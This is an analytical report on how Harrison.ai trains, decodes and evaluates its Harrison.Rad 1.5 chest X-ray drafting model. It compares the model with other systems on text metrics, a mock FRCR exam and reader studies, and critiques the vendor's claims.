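The hard negative contains the same words as the correct description, so an encoder that only associates the image with the words "effusion" and "left" cannot distinguish them. The hard negative's loss is over 600 times that of the easy negative, and training changes the encoder to reduce it. Once the hard negative's similarity drops from 0.78 to 0.50, the loss is only 0.05.

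Harrison.ai varied its hard negatives in several clinically meaningful ways, which for a chest X-ray might include changing the side, severity or presence of a finding. The company began with easy contrasts and moved to harder ones as the encoder improved.

This method depends on the original reports being correct. Suppose a radiologist missed a rib fracture and wrote "no rib fracture". Changing this to "rib fracture" produces a description that is meant to be wrong but is actually right, and training then penalizes the encoder for matching it to the image. Drafting software is meant partly to catch findings that radiologists miss, so a developer would want to find and remove such cases.

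#### Instruction tuning

In the last step, Harrison.ai connected the encoder to the language model and trained the combined model to answer questions about scans. It used about 18 million conversations drawn from roughly 6.5 million studies. Seah gives the number of studies as about 6 million, which may be rounded or may refer to the contrastive step.

The conversations cover describing a scan, checking for a suspected finding, locating it, weighing possible diagnoses and comparing the scan with an earlier one. In a conversation about the 71-year-old, the questions might be whether there is an effusion, then which side it is on, then whether it has grown in three weeks. The last question can be answered only if the training example includes both X-rays.

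Harrison.ai also oversampled rare and difficult findings, showing them to the model more often than they occur in practice. A finding that appears in one of every 2,000 studies would appear only about 3,250 times in 6.5 million studies, and the model might learn to leave it out of every report because doing so is nearly always correct.

Oversampling can cause the opposite error. Suppose this finding is ten times as common in the training data as in practice, and an X-ray contains a faint mark that is 50 times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. The chance that the patient has the finding is about 2% at the real frequency, but about 20% at the training frequency. A model whose predictions still reflect the training frequency will report the finding too often in practice. Developers can correct for this with data in which findings occur at their natural rates, but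 Mall and colleagues do not describe such a correction.

#### What Harrison.ai withholds

Mall and colleagues deliberately omit the model's architecture, its size and the exact number of training stages. The abstract mentions a three-stage pipeline, but the text describes "several stages" of early training followed by "one or more" of fine-tuning, so the three stages are probably a simplification.

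The company also withholds the prompts and "generator models" behind its training data. The term "generator models" suggests that other AI models wrote at least some of the 18 million conversations. Mistakes in those conversations could pass into Harrison.Rad 1.5, and outsiders cannot check how often this happened.

Mall and colleagues mention a "bridger" with "slots" in a passage about the model's internal signals. This probably means a connecting module condenses each image into a limited set of vectors before the language model receives it. If so, the module could lose small details, such as a hairline fracture, even when the encoder has captured them.

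Researchers can try the finished model, but they cannot reproduce it or work out which training step caused an improvement. The technical report does give the result for one step. Harrison.ai tested a separate step that trained the model to write image captions, found that it neither helped nor hurt, and left it out.

### Turning the model's output into a draft

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score and then choosing among the high scorers. Harrison.ai adjusts this process, called decoding, to reduce hallucinations. Its method is unpublished, but Mall and colleagues say that contrastive decoding inspired it. One published form works by scoring each word w twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and combining the scores:

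$$z_{\text{adjusted}}(w)=(1+\alpha)\,z(w\mid\text{image})-\alpha\,z(w\mid\text{distorted image})$$

The formula lowers the score of a word that still scores well when the image is too distorted to read, because that score probably comes from the text rather than the scan. The number α sets the strength of this adjustment.

Suppose a patient has heart failure, which often causes effusions, and the draft so far reads "A right pleural effusion is". With the real image, "present" scores 2.0 and "absent" scores 1.8, so the model gives "present" a 55% chance if those are the only two options. With the distorted image, "present" scores 2.5 and "absent" scores 1.0, because the history alone makes an effusion likely. With α set to 1, the adjusted scores are 1.5 for "present" and 2.6 for "absent". This lowers the chance of "present" to 25%, so the draft probably reports no effusion.

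Contrastive decoding cannot help when the mistake comes from the image. A fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and a model that confuses the two will give "pneumothorax" a high score because of the image. The adjustment could also be too strong and discount a patient's history when the history is right. Mall and colleagues give no figures for how many hallucinations their version removes or how many correct statements it suppresses.

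The model with this decoding is the "Core" version of Harrison.Rad 1.5. Harrison.ai also offers an "Agent" version, called HR1.5+ in the technical report, with an added layer of software that selects which models to use for each task. This layer always uses Harrison.Rad 1.5 and may add the company's other models. The Agent version may therefore draft reports by combining text generated from the image with results from other programs, much as the 2025 demonstration did.

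A second model can catch something the first one missed, but it can also add false positives. With its extra layer, the Agent version does better than the Core version on some of Harrison.ai's tests and worse on others. A company that reports a score for its drafts should state which version produced them.

The layer also has to fit the draft to a template. Mall and colleagues tested this with a chest X-ray and a template in which the sections on lines and devices, the abdomen, and soft tissue were optional. The Agent version and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly left out all three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 added "Soft Tissue: Unremarkable", and Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview added normal statements about both the abdomen and soft tissue. The radiologist must check each of these additions before signing.

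### What the clinical history changes

Mall and colleagues use a chest X-ray from Radiopaedia, a public collection of teaching cases, to show the effect of clinical history. The patient has innumerable metastases, or tumors that have spread from elsewhere, in both lungs. A PICC line, a thin tube threaded through a vein in the arm, ends near the heart. The researchers gave four models the image, first alone and then with the history "gestational trophoblastic disease on chemotherapy". Gestational trophoblastic disease is a group of tumors that arise from pregnancy tissue and can spread to the lungs.

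| Model | Image alone | Image with history |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5, Agent version | Metastases | Metastases from the known disease |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | Non-specific, with infection listed first | Highly suspicious for metastases |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probable viral pneumonia | Highly compatible with metastases |
| GPT-5.4 | Probable pneumonia | Possible pneumonia or a drug reaction |

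The clinical history changed Claude's findings as well as its diagnosis. Claude described "patchy and hazy opacities" without the history and "multiple bilateral pulmonary nodules" with it, from the same image. The findings section is supposed to record what the scan shows, but the description changed to suit the history. This helped here because the history pointed to the right diagnosis. But patients with cancer also get pneumonia, and the same tendency could lead Claude to report a patch of infection as a tumor.

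Harrison.Rad 1.5 identified the metastases with and without the patient's history, but the history improved the draft. With it, the findings section described "nodules" and left the word "metastatic" largely to the interpretation. The draft also named the likely source and recommended comparing the scan with the patient's level of beta-hCG, a hormone that doctors use to track this disease.

The draft also probably mislabeled the X-ray as a "PA view", in which the beam passes from back to front. Mall and colleagues describe the X-ray as portable, and technologists nearly always take portable chest X-rays from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. The heart was normal in this case, but in a patient whose heart size is borderline, the wrong label could lead a reader to mistake an effect of the technique for an enlarged heart.

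The case shows how clinical history can change a draft, but not how often it helps. Harrison.ai chose the case, and each model answered once under each condition. Claude also ran at its default setting, which allows some random variation between answers. A better test would use many cases and include some misleading histories. Researchers can run such a test because the public research version accepts history and prior scans as optional inputs, according to *Meet Harrison.Rad 1.5, our next-gen foundation model*.

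### Comparing with earlier scans

Harrison.Rad 1.5 can also take an earlier scan and describe what has changed. In Mall and colleagues' example, the patient has pneumonia and is on the second day of antibiotics. The reference report describes worsening on the right with a large effusion, and a new opacity on the left. The Agent version's draft reported that the opacities had spread, the effusion had grown and the left lung had a new opacity. Gemini wrongly added an enlarged heart. Claude missed the large effusion and described central lines on both sides that were not there.

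Mall and colleagues also count GPT-5.4's draft as matching the reference, although it called the effusion "small". A grader who is strict about size might disagree, and size can affect whether a doctor drains an effusion.

Software can compare two scans in at least two ways. It can give both images to the model at once and ask what has changed, or it can have the model read each scan separately and then compare the results. Mall and colleagues say that subtle changes, such as a fracture that was invisible on the earlier scan, are harder to detect when the model reads both scans together. They say the company's production system reads the scans separately for this reason.

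Reading each scan separately and then comparing the descriptions can also cause errors. In the invented chest X-ray example, the effusion grew over three weeks, but the model might reasonably describe it as a "small left pleural effusion" both times. Comparing the two descriptions would give "unchanged", the same error as in the draft. The software can also report a change that never took place if the model calls the same patch an "opacity" on one scan and a "consolidation" on the other. Measurements would help with the first problem, and a list of related terms would help with the second.

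### When an earlier report is wrong

Harrison.ai's designated device also uses the reports on prior studies, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. Those reports contain information that the images may not, such as the result of a CT scan done at another hospital. They can also contain mistakes. A language model can easily repeat those mistakes, because successive reports are often nearly identical when a patient's condition is stable, and copying the last one is then a good way to predict the next.

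Suppose a radiologist sees a lung nodule and wrongly calls it a calcified granuloma, a harmless scar. A year later, the software drafts "unchanged calcified granuloma", and a second radiologist signs the report after confirming that the nodule is there and has not obviously grown. The next draft can then draw on two matching reports, even though only the first radiologist judged what the nodule was.

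Software that relies on the old report may also call the nodule "new" if the earlier radiologist missed it. The earlier image might show that the nodule was already there and the same size, which would make rapid growth unlikely. The software can avoid this error only if it analyzes that image as well as the report.

Developers can reduce copying by having the model write its findings from the images before it receives any earlier report. They can then use the earlier report only for comparison and flag any disagreement. To measure the remaining risk, a tester could insert a false finding into the prior reports of several hundred patients, leave the images unchanged, and count how many drafts repeat it. Mall and colleagues report no such test. It would be useful in any study of the designated device, because in ordinary cases readers can rarely tell whether a correct sentence came from the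 new image or the old text.

### Which scans the models can read

Harrison.Rad 1.5 covers X-rays of the chest, abdomen, spine, pelvis, bones, joints and breasts (mammograms). Harrison.ai trained it only on two-dimensional images. It cannot draft a report from a CT scan, although Annalise Reporting could do so for head CTs in 2023 using detection models.

Extending the newer method to CT is difficult because the model has to condense hundreds of cross-sections without losing a finding that appears in only two or three of them. Mall and colleagues mention several possible solutions, including processing the volume in layers and concentrating computation on selected parts. Other companies have released models for this task. In July 2026, HOPPR introduced one that writes descriptions of the lungs, heart, bones and upper abdomen from three-dimensional chest CT, according to Imaging Technology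 News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026).

Mall and colleagues planned to add CT in future versions, with a single model for two- and three-dimensional images. Harrison.Rad 2 may be that model, but Harrison.ai did not mention any new types of scan, training data or methods when it announced the designation. If the designated device reads CT, Harrison.Rad 1.5 alone cannot be producing its drafts.

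## Scoring the quality of a draft

A tester can count a detection program's mistakes one finding at a time, but a draft report is prose, and radiologists who agree about an X-ray may describe it in different words and at very different lengths. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the median report on an emergency department X-ray was 5 words long when written by a radiologist, 46 when drafted by a model called MedVersa and 275 when drafted by Google's MedGemma. A tester comparing a 275-word draft with a 5-word report has to decide whether the extra words are errors, harmless detail or findings that the radiologist left out.

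Mistakes also differ in importance. Omitting an old, healed rib fracture from a draft rarely affects treatment, but omitting a pneumothorax could be fatal.

### Comparing words

The cheapest way to score a draft is to compare it with a reference report, usually the one a radiologist wrote for the same scan. ROUGE-L does this by finding the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words, the draft has m and the reference has n, the usual formula is:

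$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, looks for exact sequences instead:

$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the reference, p<sub>2</sub> is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. B lowers the score of a draft that is shorter than the reference. In this basic form, a draft with no matching four-word sequence scores zero.

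Neither formula accounts for what the words mean. The table below compares two invented drafts with a reference, the correct description from the training example: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

| Draft | Is it right? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." | Wrong about both findings | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| "A little fluid at the left lung base. No collapsed lung." | Yes | 4/17 = 0.24 |

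### Comparing findings

RadGraph F1 compares the clinical content of the draft and the reference. A program extracts the body parts and observations from each text, marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and records how they relate, for example that an effusion is on the left. If the draft yields d items, the reference yields r, and c of them match, the score is 2c/(d + r). This method would catch the swapped findings in the table, because a pneumothorax that is present doesn't match one that is absent. It could still miss that "a little fluid" means an effusion.

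Mall and colleagues give an example of this problem. The reference report for an X-ray of the neck describes narrowed discs, worn joints and one vertebra slightly out of line with the next. MedGemma produced "Cervical spondylosis", the medical name for age-related wear in the neck. A radiologist would accept that answer, but it scored zero on BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1.

They also compare two drafts for one chest X-ray. The patient had consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) at the base of the right lung, a small right effusion and old rib fractures. The draft from Harrison.Rad 1.5's Agent version, which can use Harrison.ai's other models, reported all three. MedGemma's draft described a different lung abnormality, stated that there was no effusion and called the bones unremarkable.

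| Measure | Agent version (acceptable) | MedGemma (unacceptable) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| BERTScore | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.184 | 0.017 |

The two drafts get nearly the same word-overlap scores and nearly the same BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. RadGraph F1 was more than ten times higher for the acceptable draft, although it failed on the two-word answer about the neck. Mall and colleagues conclude that no conventional measure reliably separates a correct report from a wrong one, which is too harsh a judgment of RadGraph F1.

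The acceptable draft wasn't perfect either. It reported fluid on both sides, while the reference mentions it only on the right.

### Harrison.ai's own score

Harrison.ai built the Findings-Diagnosis score to fix these problems. It uses RadGraph-XL, a newer version of the same extraction program, and has three parts:

1. Software decides whether the draft calls the scan normal or abnormal, and compares that with the reference.
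2. It matches the findings in the two texts with the help of a list of synonyms. Before matching, it discards words for severity and side, along with vague terms such as "lesion".
3. It gives no credit if the draft clearly denies a finding that the reference reports, or the reverse.

The synonyms allow "Cervical spondylosis" to count as correct. But because the score discards words for severity and side, as described it could give full credit to a draft that puts an effusion on the wrong side or calls a large one small. Mall and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including that the score can credit a draft that misses a subtle finding.

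The scoring software can also reject a good answer. When asked what had gone wrong with a stent in a patient's esophagus, Harrison.Rad 1 answered that it "appears migrated", which matched the reference. Version 1.5 answered that the stent had slipped out of position and was lying in the stomach. That is more informative, but the scoring software marked it wrong because it didn't contain the word "migrated".

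For free-text reports, Harrison.ai therefore adds a second version in which a large language model compares the findings. This "judge" can recognize a paraphrase, but it may be too lenient. In one of the company's examples, the reference for a neck X-ray states that the nerve openings on the left are clear apart from mild narrowing at one level, with no side specified for the narrowing. The Agent version's draft reported severe narrowing on both sides at another level. It also described one opening as both moderately and mildly narrowed. The automatic score marked this draft wrong, while the judge and the company's clinical reviewer accepted it. Mall and colleagues present the case as a mistake that the judge corrected, but marking the draft wrong looks at least as defensible.

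### Results on public chest X-rays

Harrison.ai tested version 1.5 on ReXGradient, a set of chest X-rays and reports that *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used to publicly rank drafting models. The full set now has about 160,000 studies, and the margins of error in Harrison.ai's results suggest that the company used roughly 10,000 of them. Each model in the comparison received the image, basic facts about the patient and the reason for the scan, then wrote the findings section. CheXOne, a specialist chest X-ray model, appears twice in the results because it can answer directly or reason first.

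| Model | Judge's score | Findings-Diagnosis | RadGraph F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5, Agent | 73.0% | 43.1% | 0.142 | 0.179 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5, Core | 68.9% | 49.7% | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| CheXOne, direct | 66.6% | 47.7% | 0.232 | 0.277 |
| CheXOne, reasoning | 65.0% | 47.1% | 0.238 | 0.281 |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 63.5% | 46.7% | 0.149 | 0.199 |
| MedGemma-4B | 61.0% | 50.5% | 0.208 | 0.243 |

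The top-ranked model depends on the measure. CheXOne ranked first on the conventional text scores, MedGemma-4B on the automatic Findings-Diagnosis score, and the Agent version on the judge's ratings. The Agent version ranked eighth out of nine models on the automatic score.

Mall and colleagues trust the judge most here because many ReXGradient reports have a structured layout that RadGraph-XL parses poorly. That is reasonable, but elsewhere they name the automatic score as their primary measure, and their abstract says version 1.5 leads on the "primary" score for public chest X-rays.

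Scores rose by 30 points for the Agent version, 19 for CheXOne's direct version and 10.5 for MedGemma-4B when the judge replaced the automatic score. The Agent version may paraphrase more, in which case it deserves its larger gain, or the judge may give higher scores to longer, more detailed drafts. Radiologists could settle which explanation is right by scoring a few hundred of the same drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

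The Agent version also didn't lead on every test. On an internal set of 16,558 questions about many parts of the body, it scored 46.6% on the automatic measure, against 66.6% for the Core version and 64.3% for Harrison.Rad 1. On mammograms, the Agent version scored 77.8%, a larger MedGemma model 67.6%, and the Core version 64.9%.

### The mock specialist exam

Harrison.ai's most prominent claim concerns the exam for Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), a UK specialist qualification. The real questions are not public, so the company wrote its own version of the Short Case component, with 16 sheets of 25 X-rays, all abnormal. A language model gave each answer up to five marks, mainly for the diagnosis, so each sheet is worth up to 125.

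The company set the pass marks with the Angoff method, which involves estimating how a candidate who only just deserves to pass would do on each question. The pass marks ranged from 69.3 to 77.3 and averaged 73.2.

| Model | Median score | Mean score | Sheets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5, Agent | 86.5 | 74.8 | 10 of 16 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5, Core | 73.5 | 63.5 | 8 of 16 |
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 8 of 16 |
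| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 44.6 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 38.0 | 36.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 18.0 | 21.7 | 0 |

In *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026), the launch announcement on Business Wire, the company claimed that the model passes the Royal College's exam and that no other model it evaluated does. In the version on its website, the company is more careful and refers to "a mock examination of 25 X-rays in a similar style".

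#### Did it pass?

The Agent version passed 10 of the 16 sheets (62.5%). With so few sheets, the true pass rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 82%. Its scores also varied widely. The median was 86.5 but the mean was only 74.8, so the eight lowest-scoring sheets must have averaged 63 or less, well below the pass mark.

The the phrase "the only model to pass" is accurate only if passing means having a median above 73.2. The Core version's median is 0.3 points above that threshold and Harrison.Rad 1's is 2.2 points below it, even though both passed eight sheets. A more accurate claim would be that Harrison.ai's three systems each passed at least half the sheets and no other company's model passed any.

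Seah describes the result as "independently verified using the Angoff method", but according to Mall and colleagues, the radiologists who spot-checked the pass marks work for Harrison.ai. Those radiologists thought the pass mark should be lower, at around 50%. If they meant half of the available marks, the pass mark would be 62.5. That would help Harrison.ai's models, but GPT-5.4 would still fall far short, so the choice of pass mark doesn't explain the gap between them.

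#### Was the comparison fair?

The settings for the other models are a bigger problem. Harrison.ai limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, or about 75 English words, while its own models could use 300. Claude often lists its findings before giving a diagnosis. In the lung metastases case, where Harrison.ai did not enforce this limit, Claude wrote about 100 words before the impression. If it answered the exam questions the same way, the limit would have cut off the part that earned most of the marks.

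GPT-5.4 and Gemini each had a 512-token limit. Harrison.ai turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, while Gemini could reason at a medium setting. If Gemini's reasoning counted toward the limit, the model may have had little room left for an answer. Harrison.ai's product page calls it just "Google Gemini 3", but it was a "Flash" model, from Google's faster and cheaper line.

The company's multiple-choice tests give some idea of how much the settings matter, because a short limit does little harm when the answer is one of a few options. On chest X-rays, the Core version scored 79.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 77.5%, a far smaller gap than on the mock exam. Claude scored only 59.5%, so its poor exam results probably weren't due only to the limit. For bones and joints, the Core version clearly led GPT-5.4, 88.8% to 76.6%.

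The larger MedGemma model chose the right diagnosis 79.3% of the time, but the wording of the questions may have revealed some of the answers. When asked whether a particular finding was present, the model did no better than guessing.

Letting a model reason can help, but not always. CheXOne's reasoning version, which also had a higher output limit, beat its direct version by about five points on the multiple-choice questions but did slightly worse at drafting the ReXGradient reports.

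The mock exam is therefore good evidence that version 1.5 beat these models under these settings, but weak evidence of how those models would do with room to reason and answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. Version 1.5's results also can't establish how Harrison.Rad 2, which came out in November, would do on the same exam.

#### The missing normal scans

The Short Case format contains no normal X-rays, so it cannot show how often a model reports an abnormality in a healthy patient. An older FRCR format, Rapid Reporting, tests for this because about half of its 30 X-rays are normal. A candidate has to get 27 right to pass. Harrison.ai also wrote 70 mock sheets in this format.

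The Core version passed 17 of them, the Agent version passed 11 and Harrison.Rad 1 passed seven. No other company's model passed any. The two versions ranked in the opposite order on the Short Case. Mall and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Agent version's tendency to write detailed descriptions, which lost it marks on normal X-rays. That tendency is a serious weakness in drafting software.

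When Harrison.ai released Harrison.Rad 1 in 2024, it advertised the model's average score of 85.67% on Rapid Reporting. That is 51.4 marks out of 60, below the pass mark of 54.

### Radiologists' opinions of Harrison.Rad 1

Radiologists outside Harrison.ai have judged reports from Harrison.Rad 1. In a March 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, and colleagues compared it with three other models. According to Mall and colleagues, every radiologist in the study preferred Harrison.Rad 1, choosing its report as the best in 39% to 67% of cases. It also had the lowest hallucination rate, at 5.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5, 19.3% for the chest X-ray model MAIRA-2, and 53.8% for MedRAX, an agent that uses several tools.

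The study's other results show that more reports contained errors than the 5.7% hallucination rate suggests. Seah reports that Harrison.Rad 1 had a sensitivity of 66.0% across 13 abnormalities, so it missed about a third of those that were present. Its specificity was 94.6%, so it wrongly reported an absent abnormality 5.4% of the time. For a patient with none of the 13, that is an average of 0.7 false positives per report (13 × 5.4%), if the errors are spread evenly.

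False positives were therefore probably much more common than hallucinations, so the study must have defined hallucination narrowly. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong defines it as mentioning something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier scan that never happened. A pneumothorax that the model wrongly detects in the image would be an ordinary false positive.

Other researchers count such mistakes as hallucinations. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* includes invented imaging findings in its hallucination rate, which was 74.4% across several general-purpose models and 51.7% for the best of them, Gemini 2.0. The difference in definition is enough to make comparing 5.7% with 51.7% misleading, and those models also had to read CT and MRI scans.

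Radiologists accepted 61% to 76% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports without changes, according to Seah. The range probably reflects differences among readers, since Hong's results for the four models range from 28% to 67%.

RSNA describes two of the four systems as agent-based. One is MedRAX, and by elimination the other is probably Harrison.Rad 1. If so, the radiologists may have judged text produced by the foundation model together with Harrison.ai's detection programs, and the foundation model alone could do better or worse.

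The Healthcare AI Challenge directly compared AI reports with radiologists' reports. The American College of Radiology and Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, ran it at the college's 2025 annual meeting. Participants saw a chest X-ray with a report and judged the report before learning whether a radiologist or AI had written it. They found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists'. Harrison.ai called these results preliminary in *Harrison.ai's Foundation Model Achieves Breakthrough Results in Independent US Healthcare AI Challenge*.

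The participants were strict enough to reject about one in five reports by radiologists, so 100% acceptance was never a realistic target. But they rejected about one in three reports by the AI, roughly 1.7 times the rate for radiologists.

The 113 participants gave 2,840 evaluations of only 117 reports, or about 24 per report. Repeated opinions give a good idea of whether radiologists like a particular report, but they add little information about how the model would do on other patients' X-rays. A different 117 reports could have produced a noticeably different gap.

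"Acceptable" can also be a lenient test. In a study covered by ReachMD, AI reports scored 88.4% on a standard criterion and radiologists' reports scored 89.2%, but most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace human ones.

### How to judge a vendor's claim

A buyer who sees a claim such as "90% accurate draft reports" can work through four questions.

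1. What did the tester compare the drafts with? If the answer is the original radiologist's report, a draft that correctly mentions a nodule the radiologist missed will lose marks. A CT scan taken soon after the X-ray is a better reference for many chest findings. Another option is to have radiologists judge each draft directly against the image, as seven chest radiologists did in a study covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. That avoids penalizing a draft for disagreeing with a flawed report, but those radiologists can miss the nodule too.

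2. Which cases did the test include? In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts rated 68% of MedGemma's drafts for normal chest X-rays as at least as good as the original reports, but only 49% of its drafts for abnormal ones. The same model would therefore score about 64% in a test with 80% normal scans and 53% in a test with 20%. The buyer should ask for separate results for normal and abnormal scans, and compare two products only on the same cases. MAIRA-2's RadGraph F1 is 0.346 on the dataset in that paper and 0.152 in Harrison.ai's ReXGradient test.

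3. How many of the errors could have harmed a patient? An average can hide them. Harrison.ai plans to replace its current measure with one called C6, which gives a draft six separate scores, including one for patient safety, and combines them into a weighted average. The separate scores would be useful, but the average could still mislead. With equal weights, a draft that scores 1.0 on five of them and 0.2 on safety gets 0.87, and beats a draft that scores 0.85 on everything. A buyer should ask for a count of dangerous errors per 1,000 reports, with missed findings and false positives listed separately.

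4. Who wrote the test and who marked it? Radiologists who don't work for the vendor, and who don't know which reports came from AI, are the most convincing markers. If a language model did the marking, the vendor should report how often it agreed with radiologists on a random sample. Mall and colleagues print seven examples, and their judge agreed with the clinical reviewer on all of them, but the company chose those examples to illustrate its argument.

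## Measuring whether drafts make radiologists faster and more accurate

A draft can score well when evaluated alone but still not help the radiologist, who may spend as long checking it as dictating a new report, or may sign it without correcting a serious error. Researchers look for these problems with reader studies, in which radiologists read similar cases with and without a tool. Harrison.ai reports a 49% cut in reporting time from a pilot reader study. Hospitals that used other drafting tools on real patients have measured average cuts of roughly 15% to 25%.

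### How to run a reader study

If a few radiologists reported 100 scans unaided and then the same 100 with drafts, they would probably be faster the second time even if the drafts were useless. They would remember some of the scans and would have had practice with the viewing software.

In a crossover design, each radiologist reports every scan both with and without a draft, so a slow reader or a difficult scan cannot favor either condition. In *Astra* (2026), a paper on a model that drafts CT reports, researchers randomly chose 40 chest scans and 40 abdominal scans and had four radiologists read each set. Each radiologist reported half of a set with drafts and the other half without. After a two-week washout period, which gave them time to forget the scans, they read the same scans again with the conditions swapped. The order of the scans should also be random, so that tiredness late in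 a session affects both conditions equally.

Some researchers skip the washout period between readings. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three readers interpreted 50 X-rays twice over several days, and each scan was equally likely to appear first with or without AI help. This evens out the effect of practice on speed, but memory can still distort the comparison of errors. A reader who first sees a draft mentioning a nodule may remember it when reading the scan unaided, which makes unaided reading look more accurate than it is.

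The study needs many radiologists as well as many scans. If three radiologists read 1,000 scans each, the results give a precise estimate of how drafts affect those three, who may be unusually fast or may trust the drafts more than most. The statistical analysis has to allow for differences between radiologists as well as between scans, or the margin of error will be too small.

A study also needs a reference standard, an independent judgment of what each scan shows. Without one, researchers can time the readings but cannot tell whether a radiologist who deleted a sentence from the draft was right to do so. In *Astra*, senior radiologists scored the finished reports without knowing which had started as drafts. This blinding is important because the radiologists reading the scans always know whether they have a draft.

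Finally, the researchers should measure time, missed findings and false positives in the same readings, because a radiologist who signs every draft unread will be fast but won't catch the drafts' errors. Some studies measure other things. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) had seven radiologists each read 50 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and looked at agreement on findings, confidence and mental demand. Lower mental demand would be a benefit over a long shift. Confidence is harder to interpret, because a radiologist can be confident in a wrong report.

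### What can go wrong

#### An unrealistic mix of cases

Researchers often include many more abnormal scans than a radiologist would normally see, because finding enough collapsed lungs would otherwise take thousands of scans. This can affect the measured reading time as well as accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The saving came entirely from scans where the software found nothing, on which the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. On the other scans, it was essentially unchanged (18.4 and 18.6 seconds).

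Those averages imply that about 68% of the X-rays had no AI findings. If researchers had tested the same software on a set where only 20% had none, the overall saving would have been under 2% instead of 10%. Drafting software could instead save more time on abnormal scans, because they need longer reports and therefore more typing. A single average is hard to apply to a hospital unless the study also gives separate results for normal and abnormal scans.

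The mix of normal and abnormal scans also affects how radiologists read. A radiologist who has noticed that half the scans are abnormal will look harder than one who has just read 60 normal X-rays in a row.

#### Practice

Five radiologists used drafts from a model called KARA-CXR to report 756 chest X-rays in a study led by Eun Kyoung Hong, who also led the comparison of Harrison.Rad 1 with three other models. According to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*, their average time fell by 25% over the course of the experiment, from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, although they used the tool throughout. Researchers who schedule all the unaided readings first can mistake this sort of improvement for an effect of the drafts.

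Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says the radiologists also accepted more of the drafts without changes as the study went on, which the researchers took as a sign of growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned which parts of a draft they could trust, but they may also have been checking less carefully, and the reading times alone aren't enough to tell which.

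#### Timing and self-reporting

Radiologists who know they are being timed may hurry, especially in the condition that the researchers hope will do better. They may also hurry because no patient depends on the report. Software that logs times in the background during normal work reduces this problem.

Asking radiologists how long they took is a worse way to measure speed. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average reported time to interpret a CT scan and prepare a report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes with AI, a 50% cut almost identical to Harrison.ai's. But the radiologists appear to have reviewed each case by hand before using the AI's output, so they would already have known what was on the scan. The averages also match eight whole-minute estimates totaling 210 and 105 minutes, which suggests a very small sample. The researchers call the findings preliminary perceptions and say that accuracy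 and safety need a separate evaluation.

#### The choice of average

In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience reported 30 cases with and without AI. Total time fell by 35%, from 42.9 to 27.9 minutes, and the median reduction per case was 40%. A department planning its staffing needs the total-time figure, because long cases take up more of the day than short ones.

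### Harrison.ai's two results

In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company gives one result for time and one for missed abnormalities:

- In a pilot reader study, showing radiologists a Harrison.ai draft reduced reporting time by 49% compared with unaided reading. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 43% to 54%.
- In internal validation across 14 findings that the American College of Radiology classes as actionable, on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed were in the draft.

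The main text of the announcement does not give the number of radiologists, the number of scans or the type of scan. It also leaves out the reporting times used to calculate the 49%, the share of normal scans, whether there was a washout period, and whether the faster reports were as accurate as the others. The technical report on Harrison.Rad 1.5 doesn't provide these details either, because Mall and colleagues evaluated the model's output, not how radiologists work with it.

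The confidence interval is fairly narrow for a pilot, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. But a narrow interval can come from a few radiologists reading many scans, particularly if the analysis ignores differences between readers. The interval also covers only random variation. If the unaided readings all came first, for example, practice could account for part of the 49%.

The 63% figure describes the contents of the drafts, and a radiologist still has to accept a finding before it can help a patient. The company also presents the figure as an internal validation result, separate from the reader study, so the announcement contains no evidence that the radiologists who saved time also found more.

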